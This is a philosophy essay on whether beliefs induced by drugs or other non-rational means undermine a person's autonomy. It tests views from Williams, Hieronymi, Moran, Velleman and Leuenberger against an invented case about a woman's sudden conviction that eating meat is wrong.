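# Autonomy, Self-Understanding and Beliefs Changed Without Reasons

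## The objection and the terms it uses

Autonomy is self-government, the extent to which a person runs her own life and makes up her own mind. Most philosophical writing on autonomy is about action and familiar ways of interfering with it, such as threats and lies. Belief raises a separate problem, because a drug, a hypnotist or an electrode in the brain might convince someone of a claim without giving her any evidence for it. Many philosophers hold that such a change undermines her as a thinker, even if the claim is true and she is happier for believing it. Others reply that people hold many respectable beliefs whose origins they could not defend, and that what matters is what a person can do with a belief once she has it.

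An example, invented for illustration, helps to keep these views apart. Nora wakes up convinced that eating meat is wrong. Any of five histories could lie behind her conviction:

- (A) An argument persuaded her, and she remembers it.
- (B) An argument persuaded her, and she has forgotten it.
- (C) A friend whom she has good reason to trust told her so.
- (D) She took a drug, knowing that it would probably have this effect.
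- (E) Someone put the drug in her coffee.

Here, a belief is *induced* when the process that causes it does not work through the person's grasp of considerations bearing on its truth. The drug Nora chose (D) and the drug in her coffee (E) both induce her belief. A belief is *unexplained* when its holder cannot say why she holds it, whatever its actual cause. The two are easy to confuse because the drugged coffee gives Nora a belief that is both. But if she has forgotten the argument that convinced her, her belief is unexplained without being induced, and if she remembers taking the drug, she can explain her induced belief.

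The objection to inducing beliefs goes like this:

1. A person is autonomous in what she believes only if she has control over what she believes.
2. That control consists in settling questions by reasons.
3. An induced belief is one that her reasons did not settle.
4. So inducing a belief in a person undermines her rational agency, which is her capacity to form beliefs and intentions directly in response to reasons.

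*The Right to Mental Autonomy* gives a sweeping version of the objection based on rights. It holds that each person has a right to form her attitudes in light of reasons, and that nonconsensual neurosurgery, covert drugging, subliminal messages and even advertising that gives no reasons all infringe this right. This version is a complaint against whoever drugged the coffee, whereas the numbered argument also applies to the drug Nora took herself.

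However, Bernard Williams pointed out in *Problems of the Self* (1973) that some perfectly proper beliefs do not rest on further evidence. Someone who sees rain believes that it is raining without inferring this from anything else she believes. So "reasons" has to cover what a person perceives as well as what she infers, or the argument would count against many ordinary beliefs. Nor does one belief that owes nothing to Nora's reasons amount to the loss of a capacity. She may weigh reasons well on every other subject, and may soon do so on this one. Anyone who presses the objection must either conclude only that her agency had no part in this belief, or explain how it impairs her reasoning more generally.

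### Explaining, producing and revising a belief

The objection conflates three questions about Nora: whether she can explain her belief, whether reasons produced it, and whether she can still revise it.

In every history Nora knows *what* she believes. When asked whether eating meat is wrong, she says yes at once. Whether she knows *why* she believes it is a separate question, and "why" is ambiguous. Williams noted that one belief can depend on another in two ways. In one, the second belief supports the first and the person can cite it, as when she says that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer. In the other, the link is an irrational association, which explains why she has the belief but gives her no ground for it. The drug Nora chose to take also explains her belief without supporting it. She can say exactly why she believes what she does, but her answer gives no one, including her,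 a reason to stop eating meat. Yet Pamela Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, holds that anyone who believes something can fairly be asked what she takes to show that it is true, and "I took a pill" doesn't answer that question.

Some philosophers think autonomy requires being able to explain one's reasons when asked. In their *Introduction* to a volume on epistemic autonomy (autonomy in one's thinking), Jonathan Matheson and Kirk Lougheed quote Sandy Goldberg's definition, on which the autonomous thinker has reasons, appreciates their significance and "could articulate the bearing of her reasons" if someone asked. By that standard, Nora lacks autonomy in the case of the forgotten argument just as she does in the case of the coffee, and many people will find this harsh.

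Whether reasons produced Nora's belief is a fact about her past, and she could be wrong about it. Reasons did produce it if an argument persuaded her, even if she has forgotten the argument. They also produced it if she took her friend's word, although her reasons then concern the friend's judgment and not the treatment of animals. Thomas Scanlon, whom Matheson and Lougheed also quote, wrote in 1972 that an autonomous person may rely on the judgment of others, but must be prepared to give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct, and to weigh it against contrary evidence. Nora has good reason to trust her friend, so she can meet the first demand, and nothing in the story stops her from meeting the second.

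None of the histories determines whether Nora can still revise the belief. People cling for life to conclusions they reached by argument, and a drug might produce a conviction that someone drops at the first good objection. Hieronymi describes two possible effects of an imaginary pill that causes a belief. The pill might leave a person with a belief that she also, in her better moments, finds implausible. Or it might keep her from encountering contrary evidence, including evidence about the pill, and then she could go on believing without irrationality. The second outcome is arguably worse for Nora's autonomy because, although it leaves her thoughts consistent, it cuts her off from the facts that might change her mind.

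### Autonomy as a value and as a ground of rights

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes individual autonomy as the capacity to be one's own person and to live by one's own motives rather than motives produced by manipulators. Kant's moral autonomy is a different notion, the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself, and it is not relevant merely because Nora's belief is a moral one.

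Theorists distinguish autonomy over a whole life (global autonomy) from autonomy over a single trait, belief or choice (local autonomy). The addicted smoker, the encyclopedia's example, may run her life well in general but be helpless over this one habit. Autonomy is also a matter of degree, as David Enoch stresses in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2023). A decision to stay in a job can be entirely one's own, but it is much less so if the employer has made sure there is nowhere else to go. So we need not decide whether Nora is an autonomous person on the morning she wakes up. At most, the drug has reduced her autonomy on one subject.

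Enoch separates two roles that autonomy plays in these debates. It is a value that makes a life better for the person living it, and it is a source of constraints on what other people and the state may do to her. Joel Feinberg, whose list the encyclopedia reports, distinguished four meanings of the word: a capacity for self-government, the condition of actually exercising it, an ideal to live up to, and the rights that express a person's final say over herself. Whoever drugged Nora's coffee violated her rights, but her capacity for self-government may have survived. If the objection is sound, she has lost the actual exercise of that capacity, for now, on the subject of meat.

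How much autonomy to require matters in practice, above all in medicine, where people widely accept that a patient's autonomous refusal of treatment should stand even if it is bad for her. In *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, Jonathan Pugh (2020) warns that too demanding a standard takes authority away from people whose decisions deserve respect, while too lax a standard gives authority to harmful decisions that are not autonomous. He finds both tendencies in English law. Lord Donaldson held that a competent patient may refuse treatment whether her reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent", but the Mental Capacity Act of 2005 makes capacity depend on an ability to weigh the relevant information. On Donaldson's view, a competent Nora could refuse a medicine made from pigs in any of the five histories without owing anyone an explanation. This protects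 her decision, but it does not show that the belief behind it is her own.

### Sovereignty and non-alienation

Enoch argues that the word "autonomy" covers two separate values. In his example, a man has committed himself to a diet for the sake of his health and the people he loves, but then gives in to a fancy dessert. Nobody forced him, but his choice conflicts with what he cares about most. It lacks what Enoch calls *non-alienation*, the value of shaping one's life according to one's deep commitments. Now suppose that his son, who knows his weakness, takes the dessert away. This brings the father's life closer to his commitments, but if he insists on having the dessert, he has a real complaint, because he has lost the final say, which Enoch calls *sovereignty*. Enoch credits Brudney and Lantos with first drawing the distinction, in different terms, in a 2011 paper on medical ethics.

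Nora, too, can have one of the two values without the other. Perhaps she has cared about animals since childhood and ate meat only out of habit. The belief she gets from the drugged coffee then fits her deep commitments better than the old one did, and whoever drugged her is in roughly the same position as the son. Or perhaps she took the drug herself, to please a vegetarian partner, although she comes from a family of cattle farmers and is proud of their work. Then nobody overruled her, but her new belief conflicts with her own commitments. Enoch, whose main target is nudging, holds that full autonomy requires more than having both values at once. A person's choice should match her commitments because the choice was hers.

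However, sovereignty is hard to extend from desserts to beliefs. With or without the drug, Nora cannot choose whether to hold a belief the way the father can choose whether to take the dessert, and it is not obvious what having the final say over a belief would be.

### Why nobody can believe at will

Someone who is offered a reward for raising her arm can simply raise it, but she can't simply believe that tomorrow will be fine for the same reward, however much she wants the money. Hieronymi traces this difference to the distinction between reasons that bear on whether something is so and reasons that bear only on whether believing it would be good. That the butler wanted revenge is a reason of the first kind for believing him guilty, while the fact that believing it would save one's life is a reason of the second kind. In Nora's case, the suffering of animals bears on whether eating meat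 is wrong, and the prospect of peace at home with her vegetarian partner bears on whether it would be good for her to think so.

Williams's essay "Deciding to Believe" gives the best-known explanation of why reasons for wanting a belief do not produce it. Most people cannot blush at will, but that is an accident of human psychology. He argued that people cannot believe at will because of what belief is. Beliefs aim at truth, in that to believe something is to take it to be true. If a person could acquire a belief at will, she could acquire it whether or not it was true, and she would know this. Afterwards she could not, in full consciousness, regard it as something she takes to be true and also know that she had simply willed it. She could therefore never know, of any belief she held, that she had acquired it at will. But anyone with this power must know that she has it, and Williams doubted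 that she could know this if, each time she used it, she had to believe that she had not.

Jonathan Bennett, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, answered with an imaginary community called Credam, whose members occasionally will themselves into a belief and then forget having done so. If someone tells a Credamite what happened, he either rejects the report or accepts it and usually loses the belief, though he sometimes keeps it because he has since come across evidence for it. Each Credamite knows that he has this power, but none remembers willing any belief he now holds. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a Harvard course, gives an everyday parallel: people know that they can forget things, although nobody can know of a particular thing that she is still forgetting it. It then replies on Williams's behalf that forgetting is not an action, and that people plausibly know what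 they can do through knowing what they are doing.

Bennett's other complaint, which matters more for Nora, is that the argument would rule out cases Williams accepted. Williams allowed that drugs and hypnotism can produce belief. His example is a man whose son has almost certainly drowned. A hypnotist is no use to the father if he wants his son to be alive, but seeing one is coherent if he only wants relief from his misery. Williams still thought it deeply irrational, partly because there may be no end to the other beliefs the father would have to remove. But if nobody can regard a state as her own belief while knowing that she got it without regard to truth, this should hold for a belief from a hypnotist or a pill as much as for one she simply willed. The argument would then rule out the case in which Nora remembers taking the drug and still believes. Williams also focused on plain factual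 beliefs and set moral ones aside, so applying his argument to Nora requires the further assumption that her moral belief aims at truth in the same way.

Hieronymi accepts Credam as a successful counterexample and rebuilds the case without relying on what a believer can know about herself. On her account, a reason is a consideration that bears on a question, and the question a person answers determines which attitude she forms. If Nora concludes that eating meat is wrong, she already believes it, and there is no further step at which she could fail. If she concludes that it would be good to believe that eating meat is wrong, she has formed a belief about a belief, and perhaps an intention to acquire it. To acquire the belief about meat, she must then do something to herself, much as she might do something to a coffee cup, however quick the method. Hieronymi calls the first sort of control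 *evaluative* and the second *managerial*. *Believing at Will Is Possible* (2015) takes the opposite side and draws on self-fulfilling beliefs, whose truth depends on someone holding them. Nora's belief is not one of these, since eating meat does not become wrong because she thinks so.

This supports the premise that control over belief consists in settling questions by reasons, since people cannot control their beliefs the way they control their arms. *Attitudinal Control* contains a similar view, on which people control their beliefs by revising them directly for reasons, and this control is in important respects more fundamental than control over action. But people can also control a belief by managing it, as Nora did when she knowingly took the drug. The objector therefore has to show that autonomy requires evaluative control in particular, and that freely deciding to manage one's own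 mind is no substitute. Richard Moran's contrast between making up one's mind and managing it from outside is one attempt to show this. The objector needs no such argument in the drugged coffee case, because Nora exercised neither kind of control there.

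## Beliefs settled by one's own reasons

If someone asks Nora why she has a headache, she can answer fully by mentioning last night's wine. If someone asks her why she believes that eating meat is wrong, he wants a case against eating meat. Hieronymi (2010), in *Research Overview*, points to this difference and thinks the request for a case makes sense only if people's beliefs embody their thoughts, as their pains do not. This suggests that a belief is a person's own when she holds it on grounds she thinks are good, so that it depends on her own view of the matter.

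Such an account would help the objector explain why knowingly taking a drug is no substitute for settling a question by reasons. Its best-known defence is Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). A person knows her own beliefs in a way that nobody else can, and Moran explains this by her power to make up her mind.

### Answering by looking at the world

Suppose someone asks Nora whether she believes there will be a third world war. She will think about armies and alliances, not about herself. The example comes from Gareth Evans, and philosophers call this *transparency*, meaning that a person answers the question "do I believe that p?" by considering whether p is true.

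It is odd that Nora can find out what she believes about the prospects for peace by thinking about foreign affairs, since nobody else could find out what she believes that way. Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, explains this by what happens when someone reaches a conclusion. A woman who wonders whether her neighbours own a dog, weighs the evidence and concludes that they do has thereby come to believe it. If something other than her view of the evidence determined what she believed, she could not learn what she believes by thinking about the neighbours. Transparency therefore assumes that a person's reasons determine her beliefs. Moran thinks this assumption is basic to reasoning, but he also calls the capacity behind it partial and fragile.

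In the book, Moran contrasts two questions. "What do I believe?" is a *theoretical* question about a fact that a biographer could also investigate. "What am I to believe?" is a *deliberative* question, which a person answers by forming a view. Ordinarily the deliberative question replaces the theoretical one, but this isn't logically guaranteed. For example, a man may learn from his own behaviour that he resents his brother, although he can see nothing to resent.

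A puzzle from G. E. Moore shows how strange it is to keep the two questions apart. "It is raining, but I don't believe it" is not a contradiction, since both halves could be true, and anyone could say the same about somebody else. Yet nobody can sensibly think it about himself. One explanation is that "I believe it's raining" is only a guarded remark about the weather, which would make the sentence a contradiction. Moran rejects this because it would leave each person unable to think about her own beliefs, though everyone else could. On his view, "I believe it's raining" describes the speaker and also commits her to the claim that it is raining.

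### The patient who cannot avow her belief

Sometimes a person has a belief without being committed to its truth. Moran describes a woman in psychoanalysis who learns, from her analyst's interpretations and her own behaviour, that she believes someone betrayed her. The evidence convinces her that she has this belief, but when she asks herself whether this person did betray her, her answer is no, or she can't tell. She can *report* the belief by saying "I believe that he betrayed me", much as she might report a belief of her sister's. But she can't *avow* it, and so won't say "he betrayed me", because avowing a belief means committing oneself to its truth.

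Moran argues that the patient's refusal to avow the belief is only one piece of evidence that she lacks it, and that we would need some reason to let it outweigh everything else that came out in therapy. Georges Rey, a philosopher of mind, proposed instead that "belief" covers two kinds of state, those that explain what a person does and those that the person avows, much as "jade" covers two kinds of stone. Moran objects that the patient would then have one state of each kind and no conflict between them, whereas in fact she is at odds with herself over a single question.

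The patient has to infer attitudes that other people just know they have, but Moran argues that better access to her own mind would leave her no better off. He imagines that she knows all her attitudes at once and without inference, including the private ones, and is never wrong. He calls this a kind of mind-reading that she happens to direct at herself. Someone could tell her that her sense of betrayal was groundless, and she could agree and ask what that had to do with whether she had it. Analysts recognise something similar when they treat a merely intellectual acceptance of their interpretations as a form of resistance. The patient lacks the ability to *endorse* the belief, or withhold her endorsement, in a way that makes a difference to what she believes.

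I think this is the best support that Moran offers for the claim that control over belief consists in settling questions by reasons.

Even if the patient knew everything about her belief and her analyst taught her techniques for getting rid of it, she still could not change it by thinking about whether the man betrayed her.

Nora, by contrast, says without hesitation on the morning she wakes up that eating meat is wrong, and she gets this answer by thinking about meat, even if the belief came from the drugged coffee. So although someone lacks authority over a belief she cannot avow, being able to avow a belief does not guarantee authority over it. Moran accepts this. The philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear put to him the case of a Mr A., who finds betrayal wherever he looks and can always produce reasons for finding it there, and Moran agreed that for such a man avowal can be part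 of what keeps him unfree. On Moran's explanation of transparency, the drugged Nora mistakenly assumes, with no cause to question it, that her own view of the reasons determined what she believes about meat.

### Making up one's mind and managing it

Moran calls the power the patient lacks *authority* over her belief, and he contrasts it with *control*. A person has authority over a belief when she can settle it by considering the question. She has control when she can produce or remove the belief by doing something to herself, and she could have a great deal of control without any authority.

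Moran argues that having only control over one's beliefs is a loss because of what reasoning is for. Someone who reasons about whether p is trying to reach a belief about p. If her reasoning led only to the verdict that p was the best-supported view, and she then had to find some way to get herself to believe it, her reasoning would have failed. In a passage Gertler quotes in *Rational Agency and the Struggle to Believe What Your Reasons Dictate*, Moran describes this predicament by writing that "having lost authority, I could only fall back on control". He compares it to Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler can find out how firm his resolution is only by studying his own record, then his reasons for stopping no longer settle the matter, and he is left making predictions about himself.

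The book also contains an argument that control could never replace authority altogether. Someone who treated her own thoughts and words as mere symptoms of what she believes would still have to draw conclusions from them, and in doing so she would be making up her mind. Nora's decision to take the drug illustrates this. She concluded, without the drug's help, that it would be good to believe that eating meat is wrong and that the drug would probably make her believe it.

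That argument shows that nobody could manage all her beliefs from outside. It doesn't show that she loses anything by managing one of them, and Moran does not claim that she always does. A person with a phobia knows that her fear doesn't respond to her own judgment of the danger, and she may sensibly take steps to reduce it. Moran calls this taking *external* responsibility for an attitude, and he says that some situations require it. In such cases, a person uses control to make up for authority over the attitude that she has already lost. The same is true in Gertler's main counterexample to Moran, a woman who uses meditation to bring a stubborn belief into line with her evidence. The Nora who knowingly took the drug had no such excuse, because nothing prevented her from thinking about whether eating meat is wrong. She bypassed the question because she wanted a particular answer, and this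 is a better complaint against her than the fact that she managed her mind.

Some ways of managing a belief leave authority intact. Hieronymi describes someone who cannot sleep because she is worried about whether her friends got home safely through a storm. She would like to believe that they did, so she phones them. She calls because she wants to sleep, but that wish plays no part in what she concludes when they answer. Nora would have been managing her mind in the same innocent way if she had read about how farmers treat animals because she wanted to please her vegetarian partner, although one would want to know whether she had also read anything on the other side.

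### Answering for a belief now

Moran's contrast explains what is lost, but it depends on a good deal of theory about self-knowledge. Hieronymi (2009), in *Believing at Will*, reaches a similar contrast from what people have to answer for. Someone who decides to make soup commits herself to everything that making soup involves, such as dirtying a pot, and others can ask her whether it is worth the trouble even if she never starts cooking. The soup itself is a product of her action, not an action. Hieronymi argues that a belief is related in the same way to any attempt to produce it. She imagines a Credamite (one of Bennett's people who can will themselves into a belief) who decides to believe something but fails to bring the belief about. One can ask him why he thought the belief would be good to have, but not why he thinks it true, because he doesn't yet think so.

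The questions Nora can fairly be asked change overnight in the same way. At bedtime, after taking the drug, she can be asked only why she wants to believe that eating meat is wrong. By morning she believes it, so she should also be able to say why eating meat is wrong, and her reasons for taking the drug don't explain that.

But Hieronymi's view helps the objector less than it first appears to. She holds that a belief embodies a person's answer to a question. In her research overview she makes a stronger claim, which she admits is controversial, that to believe something is to settle the question in its favour for as long as one believes it, with no separate act of settling required. This strongly supports the premise that control over belief consists in settling questions. But it also implies that Nora has settled the question of meat in all five histories, including the one where someone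 drugged her coffee. Hieronymi allows that a person can become committed to a claim because she finds reasons convincing, because she did something to herself, or for no reason at all. The objector therefore has to rely on the fact that the drugged Nora, though she has an answer and is answerable for it, did not reach it through reasons of her own.

Matthew Boyle, who shares much of Moran's outlook, ties believing more closely to reasons. In *'Making up Your Mind' and the Activity of Reason* (2011) he attacks what he calls the process theory, on which a person exercises control over her beliefs only now and then, when she deliberates and reaches a judgment. The theory makes her relation to a belief she already holds too much like her relation to something she once set in motion. Gertler quotes Boyle's comparison with a man who must answer for the munitions in his basement. Such a man is accountable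 for having put them there, or for not having removed them. A believer, Boyle says, is accountable for holding the belief now. He draws the consequence in Boyle (2011), in *Active Belief*|

: people exercise control over their beliefs mainly in holding them, and not in doing things to change them.

This helps with the Nora who has forgotten her argument. On the process theory, her part in the belief ended when the argument persuaded her. Boyle can say that she is still exercising her reason in holding it, as long as she holds it on some ground. It is less clear what that ground is. Perhaps she is confident that she once thought the matter through, or perhaps the suffering of animals still moves her although she can't lay out the steps of the argument. The Nora who trusts her friend has a ground that she can state, but the Nora who woke up with a drug-induced belief doesn't obviously have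 one, whether or not she chose the drug. In a passage that appears in *An Anscombean account of doxastic agency*, Boyle describes believing something on a certain basis as the active condition of a capacity to determine one's beliefs by assessing grounds, and the Nora who took the drug had not assessed any grounds for her belief.

Several philosophers doubt that a belief can be an activity. McCormick (2018), in *Responding to Skepticism about Doxastic Agency*, reports Kieran Setiya's objection that believing is a standing condition, like being red or owning something, and not something a person can complete. Setiya grants that people believe things for reasons, but he thinks this is only a matter of having two beliefs, that p and that q is evidence for p. Nora's case counts against him. Suppose she has long believed that animals suffer on farms and regarded this as some evidence that eating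 meat is wrong, but has never found it convincing. Then someone drugs her coffee, and the drug makes her believe that eating meat is wrong. She now has both of the beliefs Setiya requires, but the suffering of animals is not why she thinks eating meat is wrong. Philosophers call the missing relation *basing*, the relation between a belief and the reasons on which a person actually holds it. McCormick notes that many would deny that it reduces to a pair of beliefs. Even someone who denies that believing is an activity therefore still needs basing to explain what it is to believe something for a reason.

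Gertler's *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* sets out an argument by Tyler Burge. Burge holds that rational thinkers have an obligation to fit their beliefs to their evidence, and that sometimes they can do this only by *critical reasoning*, in which they assess their own beliefs and the support for them. He concludes that they must know what they believe, and not by observing themselves. His example is a juror who believes that the defendant is guilty, realises that the evidence is very weak, and still believes it. The juror has to ask how he could make his reasons change his belief. In critical reasoning that question doesn't come up, because seeing that a belief lacks support is enough to end it.

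Gertler replies that none of this depends on how the juror knows his own mind. A person might discover what she believes from ordinary evidence and still be able to drop the belief directly for a reason. If Gertler is right, the therapy patient's problem is that her belief doesn't respond to her reasons, and it matters much less that she had to learn of it from an analyst.

Christine Korsgaard, whom Gertler groups with Moran, Boyle and Burge, calls rational beliefs "active states of normative commitment". On her account, a person who notices that she is inclined to believe something can step back and ask whether the inclination gives her a reason, and she then has to decide. Moran adds that noticing is not enough, since a person could notice her inclination as a bystander would, and that she must also decide what counts as a reason for her. The drug gave Nora no chance to do this overnight,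 but she can still do it the next morning.

### Beliefs nobody deliberated about

People form most of their beliefs without deliberating, as when someone sees a kettle on the stove and believes it is there. If a belief had to come from deliberation to be one's own, people would own very few of their beliefs. Jane Heal, one of the critics Moran replied to in 2004, says that factors beyond people's control form their minds to a considerable extent. Taylor Carman objects that Moran relies throughout on an over-intellectual picture of people's attitudes, as if reflection or deliberation produced them all. He finds this picture implausible and thinks Moran doesn't need it for his main point, that the inside and outside views of oneself are distinct but depend on each other.

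Moran agrees that someone who looks round her kitchen has no choice about what to believe, but he says this is because she has no reason to distrust her eyes. If she knew she was in an experiment where some of what she saw would be unreal, she might well withhold belief from the same appearances. So her perceptual beliefs depend on her wider view of things even when she isn't thinking about it. He admits that an appearance sometimes keeps its pull despite clear reasons against it. He also denies ever having supposed that most beliefs come from deliberation. If they did, people would have far too few beliefs to cope with the world. He needs only the claim that people *can* reach a conclusion by assessing reasons, which is hard to deny without denying that anybody ever reasons.

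In the book, Moran sets an even weaker condition. He says it is essential only that there be room for the deliberative question and that the attitude be answerable to it. A man who admits that his fear is irrational must still see the point of asking whether there is anything to be afraid of, or what he has isn't fear. This seems right about what makes something a fear, but it is too weak to tell us when an attitude is one's own, because the juror's belief also meets the condition. He knows that evidence bears on the defendant's guilt, yet his belief does not change. So Carman's complaint has some force. Moran needs a condition that is easier to meet than having deliberated but harder to meet than being open to question. His kitchen example supplies one, that the belief must be sensitive to what the person takes to be reasons, so that she would give it up if she came to think it unsupported.

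Other philosophers have tried different repairs. Keeling (2023), in *Accounting for doxastic agency*, holds that a person's agency over a belief consists in her disposition to perform the mental actions that form or sustain it. The person need not actually deliberate, but Keeling also requires her to be aware of these actions as part of reasoning, which invites a milder version of Carman's charge. Ziff (2024) limits the account to *committed beliefs*, those that people can form and come to know by conscious reasoning. This handles the kettle case, but it would leave the objector unable to explain why most of a person's beliefs are her own.

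Sensitivity to reasons distinguishes Nora's histories by how her belief behaves, not by how it began. If she remembers the argument, she would presumably change her mind if she found a flaw in it. If she relied on her friend, she would presumably change her mind if she learned that he had made things up. If she has forgotten the argument, she can't notice when it no longer supports her belief, but she can still respond to new evidence against that belief. Now suppose that the drug changed her belief, and that over breakfast she reads a defence of meat-eating and finds it convincing. If her conviction fades, she has authority over the belief, whoever put the drug in her coffee. If it doesn't fade, she is in the juror's position. In both cases her reasons had no part in the overnight change, so Moran's argument still counts against what the drug did. It counts against the belief she holds by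 lunchtime only if her reasons still make no difference to it.

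## Beliefs one cannot fit into an understanding of oneself

If Nora's new conviction does respond to reasons, Moran has no objection to the belief she now holds. But Nora, a cattle farmer's daughter, enjoyed steak when she went to bed and thought eating it indefensible when she woke up. Looking back over the past month, she finds nothing that could have changed her mind.

Some philosophers think an induced belief harms a person by making her unintelligible to herself, because it has no connection with anything she has been through, wanted or thought. This objection doesn't apply to the same cases as Moran's. If Nora knowingly took the drug, she has no grounds for her belief but isn't puzzled to have it, whereas if she has forgotten a good argument for it, she may be very puzzled.

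### Doing what makes sense

The philosopher J. David Velleman has built a theory of action on people's wish to understand themselves. Velleman (2014), in *Responses to Critics*, illustrates it with someone who is crying uncontrollably, then gets hold of herself and settles down to have a good cry. At first the crying just happens to her, but then it becomes something she is doing. Velleman thinks this is because she has recognised her grief and sees that crying makes sense given that grief. If she had been unable to think of anything to cry about, she would have wondered why she was crying, and her tears would have tapered off.

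Velleman concludes that whenever people act, they aim to do something they can understand, whatever else they are aiming at. This isn't an ambition to do as many intelligible things as possible. Someone who does something only if it makes sense to her still needs a motive for doing it, such as grief. In his contribution to *Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman writes that what makes sense to someone, in the intended sense, "is what he can explain". An interest in jazz would explain going to nightclubs, so it can be a person's reason for going. In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) identifies autonomy with this kind of guidance. On his view, the self in "self-government" is a person's capacity to understand the causes of her own behaviour.

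Velleman, like Williams, holds that beliefs aim at truth, so a belief is not defective merely because its holder can't explain how she came by it. Having such a belief doesn't make Nora's actions unintelligible either. She understands why she refuses a steak, since she thinks that eating it would be wrong, though she can't explain why she thinks so.

Velleman also applies his theory to reactions, however, which brings it closer to Nora's case. He discusses someone who is drunk and laughs at a joke while judging that it isn't funny. He says the laughter and the judgment are at odds because the laughter doesn't make sense given the judgment. Nora's conviction could be at odds with her other attitudes in the same way if she still admires her parents' work and has never objected to farming. *Self to Self* describes what can happen when such conflicts multiply. Each person has a picture of what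 kind of person she is, and that picture can disintegrate if it stops being coherent or stops fitting her experience. People in this state say that they don't know who they are, although they remember their names. One belief about meat would rarely cause such a crisis, but a sudden loss of religious faith might.

People are often quick to repair such conflicts, and Velleman cites experiments in social psychology as evidence. People come to believe things that an experimenter has induced them to assert, and those who predict that they will vote turn out at a higher rate than average. These results show that what people say about themselves affects what they go on to think and do. They don't show that a wish for self-understanding causes this, since a wish to keep one's word or to look consistent could have the same effect.

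If Velleman is right about the cause, the results are a problem for the objection. Suppose Nora's partner persuades her to defend vegetarianism at dinner parties, and she comes to believe in it because that makes sense of her own behaviour. No consideration about animals has convinced her, so the belief is induced, yet she finds it entirely intelligible. The wish to make sense of oneself can also prevent a change for the better. Velleman discusses a case that the psychologist Prescott Lecky described in 1945, in which an intelligent student could not learn to spell despite long coaching. Lecky thought the student had come to define himself as a poor speller and was being true to himself.

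### What a biochemical explanation leaves out

In *Losing Meaning*, Leuenberger (2021) gives a more specific account of what can go wrong when a drug or a brain implant changes someone. The account starts from the theory of *narrative identity*, which says that a person's sense of who she is takes the form of an unfolding story about her life. This story is mostly an implicit sense of where she has come from and where she is going, and she need not tell it to anyone, or even consciously to herself. It affects how she experiences the present. For example, walking through a grocery store is different for someone who has always been poor than for someone who has never had to worry about money.

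Leuenberger argues that events get their *personal meaning*, their value to the person concerned, from their place in this story. To understand what winning a tennis tournament means to a player, one has to know that she has trained for it all her life and hopes to turn professional. A complete account of her nerves and muscles would leave this out. One can explain what a person does or feels in terms of her intentions and beliefs or in terms of her biochemistry. Either explanation can make an event comprehensible, but only the first gives it personal meaning directly.

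Anger brought on by hunger is a familiar example. A woman who knows that she gets irritable before lunch is satisfied with hunger as the explanation, so she doesn't look for the source of her anger in her character or in what her colleagues have done. She no longer takes the anger to mean anything.

Leuenberger argues that drugs and implants encourage explanations of this second kind because they work independently of a person's plans and past experiences and have no content that would account for the direction of the change. If a book changes someone's values, by contrast, its content helps to explain why she ended up with those values and not others. Illness can change a life as much as any implant, and *I Am Who I Am* (2011) holds that identity is dynamic and that it is unhelpful to call brain stimulation a threat to it. Leuenberger accepts that the disruption may be comparable but points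 to a difference in how people change. After the actor Michael J. Fox developed Parkinson's disease, he started a research foundation and wrote books. The disease forced him to change, but what he cared about determined much of the direction he took.

The philosopher Hoffman argued that explaining a change by a drug leaves a gap in a person's story. Hoffman's example is someone who says that she came to find the world worth living in because a drug blocked more of her serotonin transporters. Leuenberger replies that there is no gap. The change has an explanation that the person can understand, so her story is still coherent. In Leuenberger's view, she has lost the meaning of the change, because her new outlook is not a response to anything in the world.

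Each of them is right about a different version of Nora's case. If someone drugged her coffee without her knowing, her story has a gap, at least until she makes up an explanation, as people often do. If she later finds out about the drug, she can explain the change, but what had felt like a moral discovery now looks like the effect of a chemical.

Leuenberger illustrates how painful this can be with a patient called Sam, described by the psychiatrist Peter Kramer. Sam took Prozac for depression and lost his rough edges and his interest in pornographic videos. He experienced this as a loss, because he had cultivated and defended that style for years and it now seemed to him to have been an illness. The drug therefore changed his view of his past as well as his present tastes. Nora might similarly begin to wonder whether her lifelong acceptance of meat-eating was any better founded than the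 belief that replaced it overnight. Sam is only one patient, so his case illustrates the danger without showing how common it is, and Leuenberger calls for research into how patients describe themselves.

Four features of an intervention affect how strongly people feel drawn to a biochemical explanation. The first is speed. Helmut Dubiel's year-long depression vanished within a second when the electrodes in his brain were given a new setting, and he found the banality of the process humiliating. Prozac takes weeks to work, so a patient can think she has also come to see things differently. The second is how easily the person can picture the causal chain. A wire in the brain is easier to picture than a molecule in the blood. The third is the person's own involvement, since someone who takes a pill every day repeatedly chooses the treatment. The fourth is whether an experience accompanies the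 change. Someone who feels deeply connected to other people after taking a psychedelic can explain her new outlook as a response to that feeling.

The Nora who chose her drug was involved in changing her belief, unlike the Nora who drank it in her coffee. Leuenberger says that a person who deliberately uses a drug to change herself can understand the result in light of her plans, even though the chemical process itself has no meaning. Nora can say that she took the drug for the sake of her relationship, which gives her decision a place in her story but gives her no grounds for the belief.

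### Radical change that remains one's own

In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) ask when a changed value is *authentic*, meaning part of who the person really is. Some philosophers think that each person has a deep essence to discover, and others think that people create themselves through what they choose to endorse. Pugh and his co-authors combine the two approaches. Drawing on Laura Waddell Ekstrom's work on autonomy, they hold that a person's true self consists of those of her values and rational beliefs that fit together. These tend to last, because the person has reasons for them and can defend them when challenged.

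Pugh and colleagues argue that a sudden conversion can still be authentic, and their example is Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts show Scrooge that if he goes on as he is, he will die alone and despised. This moves him only because he already cares about not dying like that. His change is radical, but he can understand it in terms of something he valued all along. They compare such changes to rebuilding a raft at sea, where the sailors can replace any plank as long as they have others to stand on.

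Their account therefore requires that a person's values fit together now, and that they came to do so through a series of changes that were rational and intelligible to her. In the version of the case where Nora had always cared about animals before someone drugged her coffee, she meets the first requirement but not the second, because her other values did not help cause her new belief.

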